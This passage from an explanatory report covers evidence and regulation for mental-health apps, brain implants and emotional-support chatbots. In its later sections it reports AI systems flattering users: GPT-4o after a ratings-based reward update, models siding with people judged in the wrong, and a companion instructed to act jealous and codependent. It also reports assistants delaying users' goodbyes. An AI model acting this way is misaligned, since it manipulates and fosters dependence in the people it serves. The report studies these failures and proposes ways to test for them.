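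The result was a near miss, and the two estimates are close together, so Rejoyn may well have a small benefit. Patients' self-rated PHQ-9 scores also fell by 1.58 points more with Rejoyn than with the sham, about half the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest change that matters. By week 10, four weeks after the exercises ended, the difference on the MADRS had shrunk to about one point.

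The sham group, who spent six weeks remembering shapes while staying on their antidepressants, improved 80% as much as people who used Rejoyn. Without a control group, the company could have advertised a fall of nine points.

Click Therapeutics says the trial "validated" Rejoyn's approach, which overstates the result. Its claim that very few trials of digital therapeutics have used a blinded sham is fairer.

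The investigators attributed no adverse events to Rejoyn. However, they contacted participants every week during treatment and reminded those who missed sessions. Ordinary patients may not get this attention, and Rejoyn doesn't monitor symptoms or alert doctors. Like the Therabot trial, the trial therefore tested the app together with substantial human supervision.

### Motivista met its endpoint

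Motivista's course has 44 lessons, 17 goals and daily check-ins. The main outcome was the score on a nine-item interview about motivation and pleasure. Scores fell by 2.6 points more with Motivista than with the sham (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.0; FDA, 2026). In *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, Kuntz (2026) reports an effect size of −0.36 and a "62% relative improvement", which means that scores fell by 62% more than in the sham group, not that symptoms fell by 62%.

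People used the sham on 72% of days and the real app on 61%, so extra use can't explain the real app's benefit. In Limbic's trial, people used the app far more than the workbook but got no more relief from it. The two trials are a good reason not to accept engagement as a substitute for evidence that people got better.

The gains were mainly in social life and hobbies, with little difference in work or study, according to Psychiatric News' *App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia* (2026). The trial excluded many of the people most at risk, including those with recent suicidal plans, an episode of depression or unstable housing. Only four participants were between 18 and 21, but the FDA cleared the app for that age group, partly because schizophrenia follows much the same course in slightly older adults.

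A 37-year-old man had two brief psychotic episodes while using Motivista. The investigator judged them "possibly related" to the app because of their timing, while the company judged them unrelated. One case can't show who was right, but because it was recorded, a regulator can notice if more follow. If someone had the same experience while using a companion chatbot at home, quite possibly nobody would record it.

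The FDA cleared Motivista, for schizophrenia, as "substantially equivalent" to Rejoyn, for depression, which it had cleared as substantially equivalent to reSET, for addiction. The term seems odd for treatments of such different conditions, but each company also had to run a trial of its own product. Rejoyn's clearance shows that the trial didn't have to meet its primary endpoint. That is defensible for an app with few apparent risks that people use alongside medication and a doctor's care, but it would be a poor precedent for a chatbot that people use alone and whose risks are largely unknown.

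### Why Pear and Woebot closed

Pear, which made reSET, met regulators' requirements but filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Investors had valued it at about $1.6 billion when it went public in 2021, and its main assets sold for roughly $6 million. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, said that doctors would prescribe its products and patients would use them, but that insurers could refuse to pay. Medicare did not introduce billing codes for devices in this class until 2025.

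Woebot, a chatbot that mostly gave replies staff had written in advance, closed on 30 June 2025 after about 1.5 million people had used it. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She added that the agency hadn't yet worked out how to regulate large language models, which the company wanted to use.

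Both explanations suit the executives who gave them, who would rather blame insurers and regulators than their product or their spending, but they also fit the incentives companies face. A company that seeks authorisation pays for a large trial, waits for a decision, and then has to persuade insurers to buy a product that competes with free chatbots. In Motivista's case, the FDA took seven and a half months to decide, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

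Larger companies seem cautious too. In April 2026 the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which had helped develop Motivista, agreed to give Click full responsibility for it while investing $50 million in Click (HLTH's *Click Therapeutics and Boehringer Ingelheim Secure Series D Funding* (2026)). Click's commercial chief has since urged insurers and state Medicaid programmes to cover Motivista.

Stricter rules for therapy apps could leave people with fewer tested products and just as many untested ones, which is a reason to pay for products that pass.

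### Germany pays first and asks for proof within a year

Germany handles payment and evidence together. Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe listed health apps, and statutory health insurers must pay for them. To get an app listed, a company applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, which has three months to decide. The app must already qualify as a medical device and meet standards for safety, data protection and security.

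If the company has good evidence that patients benefit, the listing is permanent. If it has only promising early data and a plan for a proper study, the institute can list the app provisionally for 12 months and extend this by up to another 12. The company must prove the benefit by the end of that period or lose the listing. The study needs a comparison group, but not a sham treatment. The FDA's TEMPO pilot doesn't clearly require a comparison group.

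Insurers have complained that most apps join the list before anyone has shown that they work, and that companies largely set their own prices in the first year. Some apps have since come off the list. The insurers have a financial interest, but they are right that patients and the public bear the risk that an app doesn't work.

Provisional listing has another drawback for products that provide emotional support. Someone who loses an app for back pain can still do her exercises, but a person who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year may grieve when it disappears, as Li Linlin did. A regulator that adopted the German model for chatbots would need a plan for ending access gradually.

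### An implant that detects low mood

Deep brain stimulation delivers small electrical pulses through wires implanted in the brain. Doctors have long used it for Parkinson's disease, and researchers have tried it on people with severe depression whom nothing else had helped. Early studies without a control group were encouraging, but two controlled American trials of constant stimulation were not. In the larger one, with 90 patients, 20% of those who received stimulation had responded after six months, compared with 17% of those who had the same surgery but no stimulation.

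One possible reason is that constant stimulation does not adjust to the patient's condition. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a closed-loop alternative in *Nature Medicine*. Their patient was a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression had not responded to medication or electroconvulsive therapy.

The team first placed temporary electrodes in several parts of her brain and spent ten days stimulating each site and asking how she felt. They found one site where stimulation relieved her symptoms. They also found a pattern of fast activity in the amygdala that appeared when her symptoms were bad. Surgeons then implanted a device that the FDA had already approved for epilepsy. Whenever it detected the pattern, it stimulated for six seconds the site that had relieved her symptoms, up to about half an hour a day. Her MADRS score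 fell from 33 to 14 within two weeks and below 10, which counts as remission, some months later.

The case involved one patient, and the history of constant stimulation is a reason not to trust results without a control group. The case is still a useful precedent for safeguards, however well the treatment works.

Researchers must get permission from the FDA and an ethics committee before they test such an implant. They typically accept only people whom several other treatments have failed to help and who can understand the risks of brain surgery. Clinicians then review recordings from the device, interview the patient and adjust the settings. They can switch the stimulation off, and a patient with this type of device can pause it by holding a magnet over the implant. Depression may return when stimulation stops, so the team has to watch for that.

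### Who decides how happy is happy enough?

Eran Klein, Sara Goering and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had brain stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder about possible closed-loop versions. Some liked the idea of a device that would adjust itself. But they also worried about how much control they would have, whether their feelings would still be their own, and how the device might affect their relationships. If a woman's implant responds while she is at a funeral, she may wonder whether she is coping well or whether the device has cut her grief short, and she can't easily find out.

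Other ethicists think the worry about identity is exaggerated. Frederic Gilbert and two co-authors argued in 2021 that published claims about stimulation changing people's personalities went far beyond the evidence. Depression also changes people, and some patients feel more like themselves when it lifts. The concern about control is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on whether anyone's personality changes.

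Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a German case in which a man with a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety found, during a routine adjustment, that a higher setting made him extremely happy. He asked his doctors to leave it somewhat higher than his symptoms required, and they declined. People who think the user should set the emotional goal might side with the patient. The doctors could reply that their job was to treat his illness, and that someone who feels ecstatic is poorly placed to judge whether ecstasy is good for him. But the patient had advantages that a chatbot's user usually lacks: he knew what the setting was, he asked a person who had to give a reason, and he could have sought a second opinion.

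### When the sensor is wrong

In 2023 the FDA published guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices, which adjust treatments such as anaesthesia, fluids or breathing support according to a patient's readings. The guidance isn't binding, but it addresses problems that any closed-loop system for regulating emotions would share. Under the guidance, manufacturers should show that the sensor measures what the controller needs, that the controller works despite differences between patients, and that it stays within safe limits. If a reading fails or stops making sense, the device should warn someone and switch to a safe fallback mode. The people in charge should be able to see what the device is doing and take over.

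PAIR would struggle with the first of these, because it was wrong even about whether its users had become calmer. An anaesthesia machine would be unacceptable if its sensor got the direction of change wrong. PAIR's errors are far less dangerous, but a similar system that acted on such errors for months could keep soothing someone who was already listless.

The FDA acknowledges that its experience with physiologic loops may not be enough, noting in a briefing that autonomous mental health devices "may warrant different considerations". One difference is that doctors can measure blood pressure, whereas the best available check on a feeling is usually to ask the person who has it.

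### What carries over to conversation

Sham-controlled trials carry over fairly well to therapy chatbots. A company could compare its chatbot with the same model set to chat pleasantly about films for the same amount of time. Users might guess which one they had, but the film chatbot would still be a far better control than a waitlist. The company could also name dependence in advance as an outcome, alongside depression, and measure it after access ends.

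Limits and stopping rules also carry over to chatbots, and cost much less than a trial. The San Francisco implant had a daily maximum, and its wearer could pause it without explaining herself. A chatbot could have a default limit on emotional sessions, and should let a user leave the first time she says goodbye. If its estimate of her feelings conflicts with what she reports, it could stop trying to change them and fall back on asking what she wants.

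Dose is much harder to transfer to chatbots. Rejoyn's trial tested 18 sessions, and patients who get Rejoyn receive the same 18. A chatbot user can talk for two minutes or three hours, and the content differs every time. A trial of ten minutes a day would therefore reveal little about the effects on someone who talks all night. Even a strict limit on use would control only one product, since the user could open another.

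Limiting a chatbot to a single named condition is also difficult. A doctor can check whether a patient has the condition and whether anything makes the app unsuitable, but a conversation with a chatbot may begin with insomnia and move on to a divorce, heavy drinking and a wish to die. By then the user may belong to a group that the trial excluded, and the chatbot has to detect this from what she types.

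The software controls depend on a company being able to specify what its product will do. A reviewer could read all 44 of Motivista's lessons, but not every reply a language model might give. Scott's slides list possible hazards of generative therapy and ways to control them. For a missed crisis, the proposed controls are an escalation plan and automatic detection. For a missed physical illness or bad therapeutic advice, the slides show only a question mark.

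The prescriber may be the hardest safeguard to replace. With Rejoyn, Motivista and the implants, a clinician decides whether the treatment is suitable and can end it if the patient gets worse. Most people who turn to a chatbot make both decisions themselves, and they may have to decide whether to stop when they are least able to notice that anything is wrong.

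## What limits can be set for general-purpose assistants, and can they be tested?

People use general-purpose assistants without a prescription, so their protection depends on how the company trains the assistant, what it tests before release and what outsiders can check. Shi and colleagues cite company reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. Because people have billions of exchanges with these assistants every day, even this small share amounts to a great deal of emotional support.

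### How users' ratings become an emotional target

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training stage where an assistant can pick up an emotional target that nobody chose. A model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal strongly affects which responses the model learns to produce.

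Suppose a man tells the assistant that he shouted at his sister over dinner, and asks whether he was wrong. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Company's quality score | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You had every right to be angry" | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| "That sounds painful, but she may have felt attacked" | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

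Training favours the candid reply at 10% but the flattering one at 30%. The assistant will then tend to make the man, and everyone else who brings it a quarrel, feel vindicated, even though nobody has told it to. He also rates the reply within seconds, before he knows whether his sister is still speaking to him.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

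OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it sided with the users. It has since promised to block releases over such problems even when the numbers look good. This is OpenAI's own account, but a company has little reason to invent a story in which it wrongly overruled its experts.

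### What flattery does to a quarrel

Other models flattered people too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 questions and statements. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did.

About 2,000 of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where other Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models still sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In one case, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

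Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to an AI reply or chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's behaviour. In the live experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

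| Experiment | People | How right they felt, compared with the disapproving version | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to come back for advice. Of those who received sycophantic replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of those who received disapproval.

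The experiments had no neutral group, so part of the difference may have come from criticism making people more apologetic than usual, rather than from flattery. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as agreement. No one could tell who was right in the real disputes either, and some participants may have been too ready to apologise, like a worker who apologises to the employer who underpaid him.

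A warm tone did not change how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Making an assistant colder is therefore unlikely to stop it from flattering users, and a warm assistant can still disagree with them. But warmth has its own risk. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, it increased people's attachment to AI, so companies need to test for flattery and attachment separately.

### What developers tell their models

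In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules, OpenAI (2025) commits not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine people's autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The promise is welcome, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial.

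OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released in September, sets a more specific rule that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With teenagers, it should also avoid romantic roleplay and never present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In August, OpenAI clarified its principles on relationships with teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

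Many of the other rules are defaults, so a user or a business building on OpenAI's models can ask for a different tone. This respects people's choices, but it also means that the same model can be reserved in ChatGPT and much more affectionate in another app.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and compares the right kind of engagement to seeing a trusted friend, which people do because it is good for them and not out of compulsion. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes a blunter instruction, which told Claude to be "especially careful" not to let users become emotionally attached to it. One reader objected that this instruction would be hardest on people who have no other relationships.

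xAI instructed Ani, a companion character in its Grok app, to be extremely jealous and to act as if it were in a codependent relationship with the user, according to instructions that users extracted in 2025. Some adults may want this from a companion, but it is close to the opposite of OpenAI's rule.

### What the published scores measure

OpenAI defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. In these tests, a language model checks whether another model's replies break OpenAI's policy.

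The share of replies that followed the policy rose from 50% to 97% with that month's update, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance among teenagers. The company chose difficult cases for the test and warns that the scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

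The scores also don't measure whether anyone became less dependent. An assistant could pass by ending each reply with a suggestion to call a friend, even if its user stayed up later every night to talk to it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which was over a million of its roughly 800 million weekly users.

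In a harder test in December 2025, Anthropic had its newer models continue conversations in which older ones had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributed the differences partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Later models may do better, but a test that started with a fresh conversation would have missed this problem.

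xAI's figures show why the word "sycophancy" needs a definition. The company advertised Grok 4.1 in November 2025 partly on its high score for emotional intelligence, while its own safety document put the model's sycophancy rate at about 20%, up from 7% for Grok 4. But xAI's test measured whether the model gave wrong answers to factual questions when a user suggested them. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model can pass this kind of test and still flatter people about how they treat others.

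#### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to an assistant can give it the Reddit disputes and count how often it takes the user's side. OpenAI has also released a set of scenarios for checking its models against the Model Spec. These checks are useful, but a test of the bare model may leave out the memory, hidden instructions and safety filters in the app people use at home.

Outsiders can't see which reward signals a company used, how heavily it weighted them, what its trials on users found, or whether the same people come back every night. The company's rules for its chatbots may also be secret. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage only after Reuters asked about it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before companies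 release a model. An auditor who could also inspect the reward signals would learn far more than one who could only chat with the model.

### Seven candidate limits

| Limit | Where it comes from | A possible test | How it could fail or do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only an emotional goal the user would endorse | Manzini and colleagues; Anthropic's constitution | Ask users a week later whether they are glad of the replies they got | The company guesses what she would endorse and calls its own goal hers |
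| Say when a chat has turned into emotional support | Shi and colleagues | Use conversations in which people have marked the turning point, and count missed and false notices | A notice interrupts someone who has just written that her mother died |
| Never reward time spent | Shi and colleagues; OpenAI | Have an auditor inspect the reward signals and the criteria for release | Users' ratings reward much the same behaviour |
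| Do not resist goodbyes | The study of farewell tactics by De Freitas and colleagues | Say goodbye hundreds of times and count the replies that try to delay the user | The assistant lets a suicidal person leave with a cheerful farewell |
| Encourage human contact | OpenAI; Shi and colleagues | Give the encouragement to a random half of volunteers and see whether they meet people more | It sends someone back to an abusive partner, or reminds her that she has nobody |
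| Hand over in a crisis | OpenAI; the R Street Institute | Use long conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and have clinicians judge the replies | An abrupt hotline message makes the person stop talking |
| Let users switch emotional adaptation off | The principle that consent must be voluntary | Ask the same tax question calmly and in tears, and compare the answers | The assistant ignores distress that it should notice |

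#### Goodbyes and time spent

The rule about goodbyes is the easiest to test. All 200 replies from the wellbeing app Flourish passed, but by the rule of thumb for rare harms, its true rate of manipulative replies could still be as high as 1.5%. A regulator might therefore want to test a few thousand goodbyes. The rule also needs an exception for danger. If someone who has been talking about killing herself writes "goodbye, and thank you for everything", the assistant should ask what she means.

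A company could follow this rule and still keep people talking by ending every ordinary reply with a tempting offer to reveal one more thing. Testers should therefore count such offers throughout the conversation. Some follow-up questions are helpful, so testers would need to compare the assistant's count with a good human adviser's rather than aim for zero.

A ban on rewarding assistants for time spent would still let companies train on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI says contributed to the trouble with GPT-4o. A better rule would also stop companies from training on ratings that people give in the middle of an emotional conversation. Companies could instead ask a day or a week later, when people know how things turned out. They would get fewer answers, mostly from people who had come back, but those answers would be more useful.

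#### Notices that a chat has turned emotional

A notice could make people aware of the drift that Shi and colleagues describe, but emotional conversations are hard to detect reliably because they are rare. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 conversations involve emotional support, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both emotional and ordinary conversations. It would flag about 28 emotional conversations and about 48 ordinary ones. More than 60% of the notices would be mistaken, and people would soon learn to ignore them.

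This problem is smaller if the assistant gives notice by asking a useful question, because a question asked by mistake does the user little harm. For example, it could ask the woman with the email to her husband's lawyer what help she wants. A formal warning that she has "entered an emotionally supportive interaction" would be accurate but unsettling.

#### Human contact and crises

If an assistant asks a user "Have you considered reaching out to someone?", she may feel that it is politely ending the conversation. The assistant could instead help her write a message to her sister, or work out which old friend she would least mind calling. If she has nobody to call, she still needs a kind answer that night. The American Psychological Association, quoted in OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, thinks young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human contact,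 which supports encouraging that contact while keeping the assistant available.

The best test would check whether people actually met or called anyone. Counting how often the assistant mentions friends would be much easier, but an assistant could score well by nagging.

A crisis is harder, because the danger may emerge gradually. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals that someone may harm herself or others, and reports large improvements. OpenAI also combines warning signs from different conversations. That practice conflicts with another proposal from Shi and colleagues, to limit what assistants remember from earlier emotional conversations. A company could do both by keeping warning signs for safety and deleting the details that make the assistant seem like a close friend.

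Long conversations need particular attention. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A test with one alarming message may therefore miss the situation in which people most need help. "Handing over" a user often means only displaying a phone number. A good test would have the simulated user reply that the line is busy, and check whether the assistant keeps talking with her and suggests something else.

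#### The user's own goal

An off switch should stop the assistant from adjusting its tone and advice to change the user's mood, but the assistant should still notice if she is in danger and be just as good at tasks such as tax returns. Testers can check its performance on those tasks fairly easily by comparing the substance of its answers with the switch on and off. They can't be sure that the assistant has stopped inferring her feelings, since the model may still do so without showing it.

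The hardest limit to test is whether an assistant serves a goal the user would endorse, because that depends on what she would want on reflection, which the conversation alone may not show. Scripted cases can catch the worst failures. For example, a tester could play the man with the missing overtime and fail any assistant that follows his old request for calm without checking that it still applies. For real users, the best evidence is probably their own judgment a week later, although months of conversation with the assistant may have influenced that too.

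### Detecting dependence that takes weeks

None of these tests would directly detect a person becoming dependent. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's distress at the end of their conversations rose mainly in the final week. A tester who stopped after one conversation, or even two weeks, could approve an assistant that later caused trouble.

A tester could simulate weeks of use by having another AI model play a user through 60 conversations, with the assistant's memory switched on. The simulated user might begin with work emails, then confide more, mention friends less and start logging in at two in the morning. The tester could check whether the assistant detects the change, or whether it becomes more flattering and possessive. This would take hours instead of months, so a company could do it before every release. But it would show only how the assistant treats someone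 who is becoming dependent, not whether it makes real people dependent, because a simulated user can't become attached to a chatbot.

To learn how an assistant affects people over time, companies need to follow them. They could give a new version to most users while a random group keeps the old one for three months, and ask both groups about loneliness, time with friends and failed attempts to use the assistant less. They would have to include people who stopped using it, because otherwise the results would leave out those who quit because they disliked it or it was harming them.

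If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment, such a study would need about 110,000 people in each group to detect a rise to 0.20%. Few university researchers could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would need only a tiny fraction of them. The company should ask for volunteers, since assigning people to a possibly more addictive version without telling them would repeat Facebook's mistake of 2012.

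Comparing two versions also can't reveal a harm that both cause. A researcher interviewed in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* suggests including a group that doesn't use AI and screening people beforehand for severe loneliness or depression. Screening would let researchers see whether the most vulnerable people react differently, which an average across all users could hide.

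A model can also be replaced before a study of it ends. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. A three-month study of Sol would have ended after Astra's release. Researchers could instead study features that persist across versions, such as memory, warmth and follow-up questions. For example, one group might have memory switched off for a year, whichever model they were using.

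Long studies could also help researchers find earlier warning signs. For example, people who want the assistant more but enjoy it less in the second week might be the most likely to see less of their friends six months later. If so, companies could look for that pattern in short trials before release. They would have to keep checking that it still predicted dependence, because training a model to avoid the pattern may remove it without reducing dependence.

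Shi and colleagues want major platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness and less human contact. These audits would be useful, but like the year-long surveys, they couldn't easily show whether heavy use makes people lonely, since lonely people may simply use AI more. An auditor who could require a company to run a randomised comparison would learn much more. Companies already have most of what they need to run one. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, but it measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and didn't wait to find out how those users were doing three months later.
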